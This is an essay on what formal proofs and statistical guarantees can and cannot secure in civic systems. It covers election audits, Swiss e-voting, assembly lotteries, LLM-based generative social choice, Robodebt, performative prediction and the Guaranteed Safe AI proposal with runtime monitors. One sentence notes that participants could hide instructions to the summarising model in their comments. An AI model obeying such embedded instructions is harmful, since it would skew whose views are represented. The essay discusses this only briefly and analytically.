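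Suppose the city holds a referendum on whether a computer should score benefit applicants. The scanners count 55% against and 45% in favour, and the city sets a risk limit of 5%. In a standard method called BRAVO, the auditors keep a running score that starts at 1. They multiply it by 0.55/0.5 = 1.1 for each sampled ballot against the proposal and by 0.45/0.5 = 0.9 for each one in favour. They stop when the score reaches 1/0.05 = 20.

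To see why this limits the risk, suppose the vote was really a tie. The two kinds of ballot are then equally likely, and the average multiplier is (1.1 + 0.9)/2 = 1, so the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and cannot borrow has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. If the proposal really won, the chance of the score reaching 20 is even smaller.

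If the scanners are right, the score tends to rise. Its logarithm grows by an average of 0.55 × ln 1.1 + 0.45 × ln 0.9 ≈ 0.005 per ballot and has to reach ln 20 ≈ 3, which takes about 600 ballots. A general approximation, where α is the risk limit and m the margin as a fraction, gives the same answer:

2 ln(1/α)/m² = 2 × 3.0/0.1² ≈ 600.

For example, a sample of 330 ballots against and 270 in favour gives a score of 20.2, so the audit ends. With 320 against and 280 in favour, the score is only 2.7, so the auditors draw more ballots.

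The number of ballots an audit can expect to sample hardly depends on how many people voted, but it grows quickly as the margin shrinks. A 5-point margin takes about 2,400 ballots and a 1-point margin about 60,000, which in a small city could mean counting every ballot cast. If the true margin is much narrower than the reported one, a BRAVO audit usually leads to a full recount even when the reported winner did win, according to *ClipAudit* (2017).

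Most contests are not that close. Ottoboni and colleagues calculated that their similar method, with a first sample of about 1% of ballots, would have had at least a 99% chance of confirming the 2016 US presidential result in 42 states if the reported margins were right. Colorado has run routine statewide audits since 2017.

The risk limit is a statistical bound, like the limit on the assistant's failure rate, but its assumptions are much easier to meet. The auditors sample from the ballots cast in the election, so they don't have to guess what real use will look like. A person judges each sampled ballot by reading a mark on paper, and observers can watch. If the result is still in doubt, a full count corrects any error in the outcome.

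The guarantee still depends on the paper ballots. If a machine prints the ballot and voters don't read it, it may record the wrong choice. If someone replaces ballots in storage, the auditors will confirm a false result. An audit of the count also cannot help a resident whom officials wrongly turned away from the polling station.

### The Swiss Post system and its flawed proofs

Internet voting has no paper ballots to sample, so its designers rely on mathematical proofs. In February 2019 Swiss Post, the national postal service, published the code of a new e-voting system and invited hackers to attack it. The supplier, the Spanish company Scytl, had provided proofs that the voting protocol was secure. Within weeks, Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague showed that someone running part of the system could change votes and still produce a proof that the count was correct.

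The flaw was in the step that separates votes from voters' names. Several computers in turn shuffle the encrypted votes, and each has to prove that it neither added, removed nor altered any. The proof uses commitments, which work like sealed envelopes: a computer fixes a number without revealing it, and should be unable to change it later. To commit to a number m, the computer picks a random number r and publishes

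g^r × h^m,

where g and h are public values. This works only if nobody knows how g and h are related. Suppose someone knows that h = g³. A commitment to 1 with r = 5 is g⁵ × g³ = g⁸. A commitment to 2 with r = 2 is g² × g⁶, which is also g⁸. The person who made the commitment can therefore open it as either number.

The code let the shuffling computer choose these values without requiring proof that the relationship between them was unknown. The security proof assumed that nobody knew this relationship, so the failure was in the environment model, as it was when a recorded income of −1 broke the assumption behind the income-line proof. No canton had yet used this version in an election. But researchers soon found a flaw in the older version that cantons did use, and Swiss Post withdrew that version before the federal vote of May 2019.

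Switzerland revised its rules, and e-voting trials resumed in 2023 with a new Swiss Post system. On 29 November 2026, five cantons offered e-voting, and about 222,000 people nationally could use it, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral donne son feu vert aux essais de vote électronique* (2026). Inside IT's *Kantone weiten Tests von E-Voting aus* (2026) reports that 9,755 people voted electronically in Neuchâtel, one of the five.

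Swiss Post now invites hackers every year to test its e-voting system. In 2026 they reported six vulnerabilities and received 38,000 francs in rewards (Netzwoche's *Ethische Hacker finden 6 Bugs im E-Voting-System der Post*, 2026). None was critical, though one was high-risk, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Post reports e-voting system has no major vulnerabilities* (2026).

In the most serious recent failure, officials in the canton of Basel-Stadt could not decrypt 2,048 electronic votes on 8 March 2026, so those votes did not count. One affected voter complained, and the cantonal government acknowledged that it had violated her political rights. Inside IT reports that e-voting trials there remain suspended. A proof that nobody can secretly alter a vote doesn't guarantee that officials can count it. Rivest and Wack call a system strongly software-independent if errors are detectable and officials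 can correct them without rerunning the election. In Basel the error was obvious, but officials had no paper ballots to count instead.

### Fair lotteries for citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group of randomly selected residents who hear evidence, discuss a question and make recommendations. Organisers usually send letters to thousands of random addresses, then draw the members from the people who volunteer. They set quotas so that the assembly resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education.

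Suppose the city wants an assembly of 40 people to discuss its benefits system. Half the city's adults have no degree, so a quota reserves 20 seats for people without one. Of 400 volunteers, only 80 have no degree. If the city fills each half of the assembly at random from the matching group of volunteers, each of these 80 has a 25% chance of a seat, while each of the 320 graduates has a 6.25% chance.

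No lottery that meets the quota can avoid this gap, even though it looks unfair to graduates. Graduates always get 20 seats, so their average chance is 20/320 = 6.25%, and at least one graduate's chance must be 6.25% or lower. Giving every graduate exactly 6.25% therefore makes the lowest chance as high as possible.

The best lottery is much harder to find when there are several overlapping quotas. An assembly might need set numbers of young people, people without degrees and people from each district. Organisers had used procedures that filled the seats one at a time and checked the quotas, which could leave some volunteers with almost no chance of selection.

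In 2021 Bailey Flanigan and colleagues published an algorithm in *Nature* that assigns probabilities to whole assemblies that meet the quotas. It first makes the lowest individual chance of selection as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. By this measure, the chances are provably as close to equal as the quotas allow. Organisers had already used the algorithm for more than 40 assemblies when the paper appeared.

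This guarantee covers the draw from the volunteers, but not the decision to volunteer. Suppose the city has refused a benefit to 30% of its adults without degrees, and those people trust it less. If 1% of them volunteer, compared with 3% of other adults without degrees, they make up

(0.3 × 1%) / (0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 3%) = 12.5%

of the volunteers without degrees. They can then expect two or three of the 20 seats, though their share of the population would give them six. The lottery is exactly as fair as the theorem promises, yet the assembly hears too little from the people who know most about refusals.

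The city could add a quota for people whose applications it has refused, since it knows how many there are. It can't do the same for traits that nobody measures, such as confidence in speaking to officials. In 2020, Flanigan and colleagues also proposed estimating how likely each kind of person is to volunteer and adjusting the lottery to compensate. This helps only to the extent that the estimates are accurate, and no adjustment can select the kinds of people who never volunteer.

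### Choosing statements that represent everyone

Assemblies are small because discussion in large groups is difficult. Thousands of people can write down their views online, but somebody then has to summarise them. A language model can do this in seconds, though it may leave some people out. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a procedure that provably doesn't leave out any large group with a shared view, provided the model's answers to certain questions are accurate.

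Suppose 100 people write about a policy, and the organisers want five statements, each representing 20 people. The candidates include every statement that anyone could write, so nobody can rate them all. The procedure instead relies on two kinds of query:

- **Discriminative query:** how highly would this person rate this statement?
- **Generative query:** for a given group and a number r, which possible statement has the highest r-th best rating in the group?

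With r = 20, the generative query looks for a statement that 20 people in the group all rate as highly as possible, whatever the others think of it. The procedure uses it as follows:

1. Find the statement with the highest 20th-best rating among all 100 people, and add it to the list.
2. Use discriminative queries to find the 20 people who rate it highest. They now have their statement and leave the group.
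3. Repeat with the remaining 80 people, then 60, 40 and 20.

The result has a property that Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation. It requires a way to assign each person to one statement, with the same number of people per statement (up to rounding), so that there is no overlooked group. For n people and k statements, an overlooked group is one for which some possible statement α and some rating θ meet all of these conditions:

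- The group has at least n/k members, here 20.
- Every member would rate α at θ or higher.
- Every member rates their assigned statement below θ.

The proof is by contradiction. If there were an overlooked group, the whole group would still be present at the start of the round in step 2 when its first member left. So α would be a possible choice that at least 20 people would rate at θ or higher. The procedure picks the best statement by that measure, so all 20 people who left in that round would have rated their statement at θ or higher. One of them belongs to the overlooked group, which contradicts the third condition.

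The balance requirement prevents a misleading summary. If 90 people favour a policy and 10 oppose it, a list with one statement for each side would make the group look evenly divided.

The guarantee does not ensure that everyone is well represented. A group of 19 people with a shared view is not guaranteed a statement. For a group of 20, the requirement is met if one member is satisfied, even if the other 19 dislike their statements. Fish and colleagues show that a stronger version, ruling out any statement that everyone in a group prefers to their assigned one, can be impossible to satisfy.

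Large consultations are harder because a language model can process only so much text at once. If each generative query can cover only an eighth of the participants, any procedure that always achieves the guarantee needs exponentially many queries. However, this result comes from contrived cases. If the variety of people's opinions is limited, a random sample of participants is enough for each query, and the required sample size does not grow with the number of participants. The sample may still be large, because its size grows with the fourth power of the number of statements.

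### What the abortion experiment showed

In August 2024, for a revised version of their paper, Fish and colleagues tested the procedure on the subject of abortion. They asked 100 US residents to describe their views in detail and to rate how well each of five example statements captured those views, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). GPT-4o answered the procedure's queries.

To check the discriminative query, Fish and colleagues hid one of each person's ratings and had the model predict it from that person's other answers. Across 500 predictions, the average error was 0.93 points. When two true ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. The generative query was harder to check. The people who supplied the opinions never rated the new statements, so the researchers had to judge those statements using the model's own predicted ratings.

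Three of the five final statements favoured legal abortion, one opposed it, and the fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported it in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 residents rated these statements and five others that GPT-4o wrote when simply asked for a representative list. For each list, the researchers then assigned 20 people to each statement to maximise the average rating.

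| | Procedure | Simple request to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the assigned statement | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| "Excellently" or "exceptionally" represented | 84 of 100 | 78 of 100 |
| Less than "well" represented | 1 | 3 |

The high ratings in both columns are partly due to the assignment, which the researchers chose after seeing people's ratings. The procedure did slightly better than the simple request. Its main advantage is that it gives a reason to expect similar results on another topic.

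Fish and colleagues also checked for overlooked groups, using each list's statements as alternatives to the other's. The largest group with a shared complaint had five members for the procedure's list and nine for the list from the simple request, well below the 20 needed for a violation. The result is encouraging, but the check covered only five alternatives out of a practically unlimited number.

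### When the model answers wrongly

The proof assumes perfect answers to the queries. In a follow-up with the same main title, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, worked out how much of the guarantee survives when the answers are wrong. Suppose predicted ratings can be off by up to β points, and the generative query can return a statement that its supporters like up to δ points less than it should. A modified procedure then guarantees that no sufficiently large group falls short by more than

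2β + δ points.

If the model also finds a statement with only 80% of the best statement's support, a group needs 25 members instead of 20 to be guaranteed protection. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no other procedure can improve on 2β + δ.

If β = 1 and δ = 0 on the scale from the abortion experiment, a group whose members would all rate some statement at 6 might be assigned statements that they rate at only 4. With β = 3, the possible shortfall is 6 points, the whole length of the scale, so the guarantee rules nothing out. The measured error of 0.93 can't be used as β because it is an average, and β has to cover the worst prediction. Boehmer and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o "comes without guarantees on the query answers".

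They tested their version on comments from 41 people in an online consultation about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. About 5% of the alternative statements they sampled revealed an overlooked group, compared with 13% to 37% for four simpler methods. But GPT-4o also supplied the ratings for this test, through a different prompt, and its answers to the two prompts correlated only weakly. The result therefore needs confirmation from real participants.

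Other researchers doubt that language models can predict people's preferences well enough. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) finds this ability weak, especially on contested topics, where the method would be most valuable. The abortion experiment seems to contradict this, but its participants spent a median of 26 minutes on the survey and gave the model several ratings to learn from. Most people who comment on a city's website will write a sentence or two. Participants could also influence the summary by hiding instructions to the model in their comments.

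Fish and colleagues suggest a safeguard for important decisions. Participants would rate the final list alongside statements that they wrote. If enough participants preferred one of these statements to those on the list, they would count as an overlooked group and the organisers would reject the list. Like a risk-limiting audit, this checks the result against evidence from people and doesn't require trust in the software. It covers only the statements that participants wrote, but those are the ones they are most likely to complain about losing.

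### Polis, Community Notes and the Habermas Machine

Three better-known systems are designed to find common ground rather than produce a list of differing views. According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), generative social choice was then the only method of AI-assisted deliberation with provable guarantees of representation, so users of the other three systems have to rely on other evidence of representation.

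Governments in Taiwan and Australia have used Polis, an online platform where participants write short statements and vote on each other's. The software sorts people with similar votes into opinion groups, then highlights statements with high approval in every group. If the organisers publish the votes, anyone can recount them. But each person votes on only a small fraction of the statements (*The New Mathematics of Democracy*, 2026), so the software has to work with many missing votes.

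Requiring approval in every opinion group also doesn't protect minorities that don't form their own opinion group. Suppose one group has 60 members and another has 40, and a statement wins 80% approval in the first and 75% in the second. Then 12 + 10 = 22 people don't approve. If 18 of the 100 participants are disabled, all 18 could be among those 22, and the statement would still count as common ground.

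**Community Notes** is the system that X, formerly Twitter, uses to add context to misleading posts. Volunteers write notes and rate whether others' notes are helpful. In simplified form, the software explains each rating as

baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant).

Suppose the baseline is 0.5, and raters have viewpoints of +1 or −1. If raters on one side give a note 1 and those on the other give it 0, a slant of 0.5 fully explains the ratings, and the note's helpfulness is zero. If both sides give it 1, its slant is zero and its helpfulness is 0.5. Only notes whose helpfulness passes a threshold appear under posts, so a note needs support across the main political divide.

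X publishes the code and ratings behind Community Notes, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. There is also evidence that notes reduce the spread of misinformation. But *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) says that such methods have no formal guarantees. Agreement between opposing sides also doesn't prove that a note is true.

**The Habermas Machine**, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in 2024, writes a single statement for a group to endorse. A language model drafts 16 statements from the members' opinions. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting method called the Schulze rule picks a winner. After four rounds, the members rank the four winners themselves, and the same rule picks the final statement. In the developers' experiments, members' views moved closer together, and minority opinions influenced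 the result on average.

That average does not guarantee anything for a particular group, because the Schulze rule lets a slight majority prevail. Chooi and colleagues give an example in which the model drafts 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If people consider the neutral statements interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insulting one, the rule selects it.

They propose a different test, based on work by Hervé Moulin in the 1980s. A group can block a statement if its members all prefer a large enough share of the possible statements. The smaller the group, the larger that share has to be:

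share of statements preferred > 1 − (group's share of the people).

A group of 30% therefore needs to agree on more than 70% of the statements. In the example, 99% of the statements are neutral, so any two people out of 100 who dislike the insult can block it. The statements that no group can block are called the proportional veto core.

To find such a statement, the model generates many statements, then people chosen at random each delete the one they like least until one is left. Chooi and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no group can block the remaining statement by more than a small margin ε, and that the number of statements needed doesn't depend on how many people there are.

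The number can be large, though. For a margin of 10 percentage points and a 5% chance of failure, their formula gives about 10,800 statements, and the first person would have to read all of them to find the worst. In practice, a language model would have to predict people's choices, which brings back the problem of wrong answers. So far, Chooi and colleagues have tested the method only on simulated people whose preferences ChatGPT generated.

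The guarantee also depends on which statements the model tends to write, because those determine how much a group has to agree on before it can block anything. If the model rarely wrote statements that a minority could accept, the minority would have little power. Whoever chooses the model and its prompt can therefore influence the result, just as a supplier can influence a fairness proof by choosing the population model.

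### A representative list is not yet a decision

Suppose the city asks residents how to improve the benefits system, and 40% of respondents mistakenly believe that nobody can appeal against a refusal. A proportional list of five statements might include two based on this mistake. The list would accurately represent opinion but be a poor basis for policy. Members of a citizens' assembly can hear from an expert and change their minds, whereas a summary of survey answers reflects what people believed when they responded.

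*The Deliberative Deficit* makes the related criticism that a language model taking part in deliberation can write a fluent statement that seems to reconcile two sides when nobody has worked through the disagreement. This seems right, although it applies less to the Habermas Machine, whose users read and rank the drafts and did change their views. Even there, growing agreement is not evidence that a group has moved towards a better answer.

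People can feel that a statement represents them and still not accept a law based on a different one. In the abortion experiment, 84 of 100 people thought that one of the five statements captured their own view very well. Fish and colleagues did not ask whether they would accept a law based on any of the other four, and many surely would not. The five statements describe the disagreement but do not settle what the law should be.

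An election settles the matter because the law makes the result binding on the losers too. A consultation has no such rule unless the council adopts one. The city could give its assembly the list of statements as a starting point, let the members hear evidence and debate, and have them vote on the final recommendations by paper ballot. Anyone could then check the count, and the council could commit in advance to answering each recommendation in public.

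## Why a proved property does not settle the effect on people

Suppose the assembly recommends that a caseworker approve every refusal, the council agrees, and the supplier proves that the letter service follows the rule. The council then wants to announce that the change protects families from wrongly losing benefits. That may be true, but the proof supports it only together with several claims about people and institutions that no verifier has checked.

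### Four premises between the proof and the benefit

The proof establishes that the software satisfies the property Φ whenever the environment model E holds. To conclude that people are better off, the city also needs four premises:

1. Φ captures the aim.
2. E is true where the city uses the system.
3. Staff and residents act as the city assumed.
4. No larger harm arises elsewhere.

The aim is for eligible families to keep their benefits. Φ covers only refusal letters, so it does not apply to a family whose application waits in a queue for months and never gets a decision. E still assumes that nobody has stolen a caseworker's password.

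The third premise is strictly part of the second, since people belong to the system's surroundings. It has its own line because engineers tend to write E to cover data formats, disks and passwords, and leave out how people behave. If the assistant proposes 20,000 refusals a year and five caseworkers each work 220 days, each caseworker must consider about 18 refusals a day. That allows 25 minutes per case if they do nothing else. If phone calls take half the day, they have 12 minutes per case, and some will start approving refusals without reading the file.

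The fourth premise is about what those caseworkers would otherwise have done. The new rule might prevent 500 wrong refusals a year but make everyone else wait two weeks longer for a first payment. Whether that is better overall depends on how badly people need the money in those two weeks.

If the city is 90% sure of each of the four premises, the chance that all four hold could be as low as 60%, because in the worst case the four 10% chances of error add up to 40%. The certainty of the proof doesn't raise that figure. If a premise is false, the proof is no longer a reason to believe that people are better off, though this doesn't show that they are worse off.

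### What the early critics of program proofs argued

Computer scientists have long discussed the gap between a proof and its usefulness. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) predicted that program verification was "bound to fail". They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, retell it and use it in other work. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. Nobody would read a 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program, so no community could correct it in the same way.

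Proof assistants have largely answered this objection, because a small program can check every step that people are unwilling to read. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a machine-checked proof of the four-colour theorem. *Social processes, program verification and all that* (Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan, 2009) accepts that people develop proofs and programs socially, but argues that formal verification can make the collaboration easier. People still have to read and debate the statement being proved, which is usually much shorter than the proof.

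De Millo and his co-authors also thought that full automation was out of the question, and that for any real program the message on the screen "will never read 'VERIFIED'". The proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 for widely used libraries and for Signal's code contradict that prediction. Helwer (2026), in *The changing role of finite-state model checking*, calls the summer's progress in automated theorem proving astonishing and suggests that it may upset a long-standing compromise, in which engineers settled for an easier automatic check that gave them perhaps 80% of the confidence of a proof.

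The remaining objections from De Millo and colleagues hold up better today. A requirement begins as an informal wish, so the step from the wish to a formal statement must be informal too. The specifications of working systems are also long and peculiar. The French national railway's payroll, for example, used more than 3,000 pay rates. A programmer who sees "VERIFIED" still doesn't know how dependable the program is, or what happens when it runs under conditions outside its limits. De Millo and colleagues feared a "Titanic effect", in which designers who believe a system cannot fail remove its safeguards, making the eventual failure far worse. A city might do this by cutting its appeals staff once the rules module has a proof.

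Ivan Gavran reassessed the 1979 paper in August 2026. According to Aktagon Signals' *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (2026), an AI-written summary of his essay, the paper's claim about automation has weakened most. The summary says it is still true that something gets lost when people turn informal requirements into formal ones, and that reliability also takes peer review, layered defences and economic trade-offs. It dismisses the fear that a "VERIFIED" stamp would lead engineers to neglect other defences, because this assumes the worst of them. That dismissal seems too quick for a public agency, where the person who sets the appeals budget may not know about the proof's assumptions.

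A deeper criticism is that a proof can miss errors in the model of the world that a program and its specification share. Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, made this argument in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), a talk to a congress of physicians about accidental nuclear war. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack after its radar detected the rising moon. The officers on duty doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York. Smith argues that a proof would probably not have exposed the problem, because people would have based both the program and its specification on the same model of the sky, which did not include the moon.

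Brian Cantwell Smith argues that a proof of correctness compares two formal descriptions, the specification and the program. He proposes calling this "relative consistency" instead of correctness. Logicians have a precise theory of how a program relates to a model, but nobody has such a theory of how the model relates to the world.

Smith's smallest example is a program that splits a number C into two factors, with the specification A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, as the specification allows. If the specification's author then forbids 1, the program can return −1 and −14. The author learns what the specification left out only by seeing an unwanted answer.

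Larger systems also raise the question of whose wishes count. Smith imagines a public that wants peace, a president who takes this to mean a strong defence, officials who order weapons, and so on down to a technician who must write code that responds to a change from two volts to four. A benefits system has a similar chain, from a parliament that wants to relieve poverty to a programmer whose code compares two numbers. The supplier will usually take Φ from near the bottom of the chain, where statements are precise enough to prove.

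Smith also noticed that designers avoid having to predict human operators by specifying what the system does relative to the operators' actions. They therefore prove something about the system's internal behaviour instead of its effect. The rule about refusals is an example, because it refers to a caseworker's approval but not the thought behind it.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, later made a similar point from experience. In a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, who connects her argument with Smith's, she writes that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. If she is right, proving that the code met its requirements would have prevented few of those accidents.

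The philosopher James Fetzer argued in 1988 that verification is impossible in principle, because a proof concerns an abstract program and cannot guarantee what a physical computer will do when it runs the real one. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) replies that physicists routinely use mathematical models to make good predictions about real objects. He thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who wants to abandon testing. The developers of the verified seL4 kernel still test the code that is assumed correct in the proof, the kernel's speed, its use with other software, and whether its interface behaves as people intended.

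Paulson's reply is convincing for computers. A chip manufacturer can test the same circuit millions of times, and the physics will be the same next year. His argument applies less well to a benefits office, because the way people respond to a rule, unlike physics, may change once they know about it.

### Robodebt, where the arithmetic was right

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how badly the first premise can fail in a simple system. The government used it from 2016 to 2019 to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. It had no learned component, and its central calculation was a division.

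Australian law bases many benefits on a person's income in each fortnight. The tax office supplied only the totals employers had reported for longer periods, often a whole year. If a total didn't match the earnings someone had declared to the benefits agency, and she didn't supply the missing details, the system spread the total evenly over the period and recalculated the benefits she should have received.

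Suppose a person earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, so her income averages $1,000 a fortnight. Under a simplified benefit rule, the government pays $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above $300.

| | Fortnights in work (13) | Fortnights out of work (13) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $600 |
| Income the system infers | $1,000 | $1,000 |
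| Benefit the system calculates | $250 | $250 |

She received $7,800 while out of work, which was the right amount. The system infers that she had an income of $1,000 in each of those fortnights and was entitled to only $250, so she receives a demand for 13 × $350 = $4,550.

A verifier would have passed the code. For any yearly income Y, the program assigns Y/26 to each fortnight, and the 26 amounts add up to Y. It also correctly calculates a benefit of $250 for an income of $1,000. A supplier could have proved both properties for every possible income and accurately described the system as formally verified.

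The property that matters is that the system never demands money from someone who received the correct amount for her actual income in each fortnight. A verifier would quickly have found a counterexample like the one above, but no repair to the code would have removed it. Suppose a second person earned $1,000 in every fortnight but declared nothing in 13 of them and received $600 each time. She does owe $4,550. Her yearly income is $26,000 and her benefits total $7,800, the same as for the first person. A program that receives only these totals has to give both people the same answer, so it must be wrong about at least one of them.

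A careless auditor could still have missed the fault. If the supplier had written the right property but added "everyone earns the same amount in each fortnight" to the environment model, the proof would have succeeded. The error would have been in the second premise instead of the first, and the system would have produced the same false debts.

The third premise failed too. Before Robodebt, staff investigated mismatches, sometimes by contacting employers. Under the new system, recipients had to disprove the figure, often with payslips from several years earlier. Some letters went to old addresses. Without these staff checks, the agency went from starting about 20,000 cases a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

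In June 2021, the Federal Court approved a settlement and found that the government had claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The government had already begun to refund the money, and the settlement added A$112 million. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

A Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Two mothers testified about sons who had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts. The Commission found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that income averaging did not comply with the law, but that the proposal that went to Cabinet did not disclose this. It made 57 recommendations, including that agencies should let independent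 experts examine the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions.

So Australia needed more than a better specification. The lawyers had already identified the right property, in ordinary prose, and officials went ahead without it. Kleppmann offers an economic reason for this kind of neglect. He describes software bugs as a negative externality, a cost that falls on users and not on the developers who could prevent it. Robodebt is an extreme case, because a false debt looked like a saving in the government's accounts. A written property protects people only if somebody outside the agency can see it and insist that the agency satisfy it.

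### When a prediction changes what it predicts

Robodebt's assumption that people had steady incomes was false from the start. In other cases, the environment model is true when the supplier completes the proof, but the system's use later makes it false.

In 2020 Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt introduced the term performative prediction for this situation, in which a model changes the population it predicts. They write D(θ) for the population that results when people use a model with settings θ. Ordinary machine learning treats the population as fixed, but here it depends on the model, so the relevant error is that of model θ on D(θ). They call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the population it creates, so that retraining on that population would leave it unchanged.

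Suppose the city predicts the share of applications that will contain an error, and prints more warnings on the form when the prediction is higher. Warned residents take more care, so the actual error rate is 20% − 0.5θ, where θ is the predicted rate. The first model, trained before there were any warnings, predicts 20%. The actual rate then falls to 10%. A model retrained on the new data predicts 10%, so the city prints fewer warnings and the rate rises to 15%. With further retraining, the rate moves to 12.5%, then 13.75%, and eventually settles at about 13.3%, the stable point.

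If residents reacted more strongly, with 1.2 in place of 0.5, a prediction of 20% would eliminate errors, the next prediction of zero would bring them back to 20%, and retraining would go back and forth forever. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles down if

ε < γ/β,

where ε measures how strongly the population reacts to a change in the model, γ how sharply the model's loss curves around its lowest point, and β how fast the slope of the loss can change. With the usual squared error, the limit in this example is 1, so 0.5 converges and 1.2 comes with no such promise.

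Even a stable model can do harm. Suppose the assistant offers a phone call to residents if a model gives them at least a 70% chance of finishing their applications, and that 90% of residents finish with a call and 50% without one. If the model starts by predicting 50% for residents of the south of the city, they get no calls, 50% finish, and the prediction is correct. If it starts by predicting 90%, they get calls, 90% finish, and the prediction is also correct. Both models are accurate and stable, but the second leads to 400 more completed applications for every 1,000 residents, so the city could not choose between them by testing or proving their accuracy.

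Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues analysed the medical version of this problem in 2025. If doctors give less intensive treatment to patients with a poor prognosis, a model's prediction of a poor outcome can help cause it. They proved mathematically that such a model can harm a group of patients and still separate high-risk from low-risk patients as well as before, so routine monitoring of its accuracy would not reveal the harm. They also examined calibration. If a model is well calibrated, outcomes it predicts with a probability of, for example, 30% occur 30% of the time. In their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it cannot have changed the outcomes, so it has been no use for choosing treatments.

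Accurate predictions can also fail to have any effect. In a 2025 study, Perdomo and other co-authors examined nearly ten years of data from Wisconsin, where schools use an early-warning system to identify pupils at risk of dropping out. The predictions were highly accurate, including for pupils from disadvantaged groups, but the researchers found no evidence that the system had raised graduation rates. Most of the useful information was about the school rather than the pupil, so giving every pupil in a school the same probability of graduating would have been almost as accurate. This suggests that even an accurate list of individual pupils was the wrong tool for the problem.

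### Fair lending and its delayed effects

In 2018 Lydia Liu and colleagues showed that a fairness rule can hurt the group that it is meant to help. They studied lending. A borrower who repays gains credit score, and one who defaults loses it, so a loan can leave someone worse off than a refusal would have. In simulations with American credit data, they used a gain of 75 points for repaying and a loss of 150 for defaulting. With those figures, a loan raises a person's expected score only if her chance of repaying is above two thirds:

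75p − 150(1 − p) > 0, which gives p > 2/3.

A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan needs at least an 80% chance of repayment to break even. It therefore turns away some people who would probably have benefited from a loan.

In an invented group of 100 applicants, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 30 have a 70% chance, and 50 have a 50% chance. The lender approves those most likely to repay first.

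| Lending policy | Loans approved | Average change in score across the group |
|---|---|---|
| Highest profit | 20 | +10.5 |
| Same approval rate as another group, at 50% | 50 | +12.8 |
| Same approval rate as another group, at 90% | 90 | −2.3 |

A verifier could prove that a lender approves two groups at equal rates, and the formula would be the same whether that rate was 50% or 90%. But the effect on people would differ. At 50%, this fairness rule helps the group it is meant to help more than profit-seeking does, while at 90% it harms that group because many of the extra borrowers default.

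Liu and colleagues proved more generally that requiring equal approval rates can improve, preserve or lower a group's average score. The same is true of requiring equal approval rates among the people who would repay. In their model, a lender that only maximises profit does not lower the average, provided that a default does relatively more damage to the lender's profit than to the borrower's score. That lender may still lend far less than would be best for the group.

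The model covers only one round of lending and measures welfare by credit score. A loan that paid for a car repair and saved someone's job would count as a benefit only if the borrower also repaid it. Still, the model's lesson applies to the city's reviews of benefit applications. An early review may spare a family a large debt later, or it may frighten them into withdrawing a valid claim. A rule that equalises review rates could therefore help or harm a group, depending on how often each happens.

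### The proposal to model the world as well

One response to proofs that cover only the software is to extend them to its effects on its surroundings. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a May 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, including Jeannette Wing, proposes this for powerful AI systems. In its design, a world model describes mathematically how actions affect the system's surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. Before the AI's proposed action or plan goes ahead, a verifier has to prove that the chance of an unacceptable effect is below a chosen limit.

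The world model doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen. It can contain a whole set of possibilities, and the proof then has to cover the worst of them:

P(unacceptable effect) ≤ δ in every version of the world that the model allows.

Defenders call such a model a sound overapproximation. It might guarantee that tomorrow's temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature, and for some purposes that is enough. While the AI is in use, a monitor compares events with the world model. If events don't match the model, a simpler and more cautious system takes over.

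One critic, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, maintains Hypothesis, a popular program for testing software against stated properties. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he distinguishes four levels: the property people want, the specification, the implementation, and reality. Each step between them can go wrong. He argues that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody then has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather have researchers list directly what could go wrong and why they think it would or wouldn't happen.

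Hatfield-Dodds's main example is a 2023 proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that machines for making DNA should require a proof that each sequence is safe for humans. He considers this far beyond present science because biologists don't know what all the DNA in the human body does.

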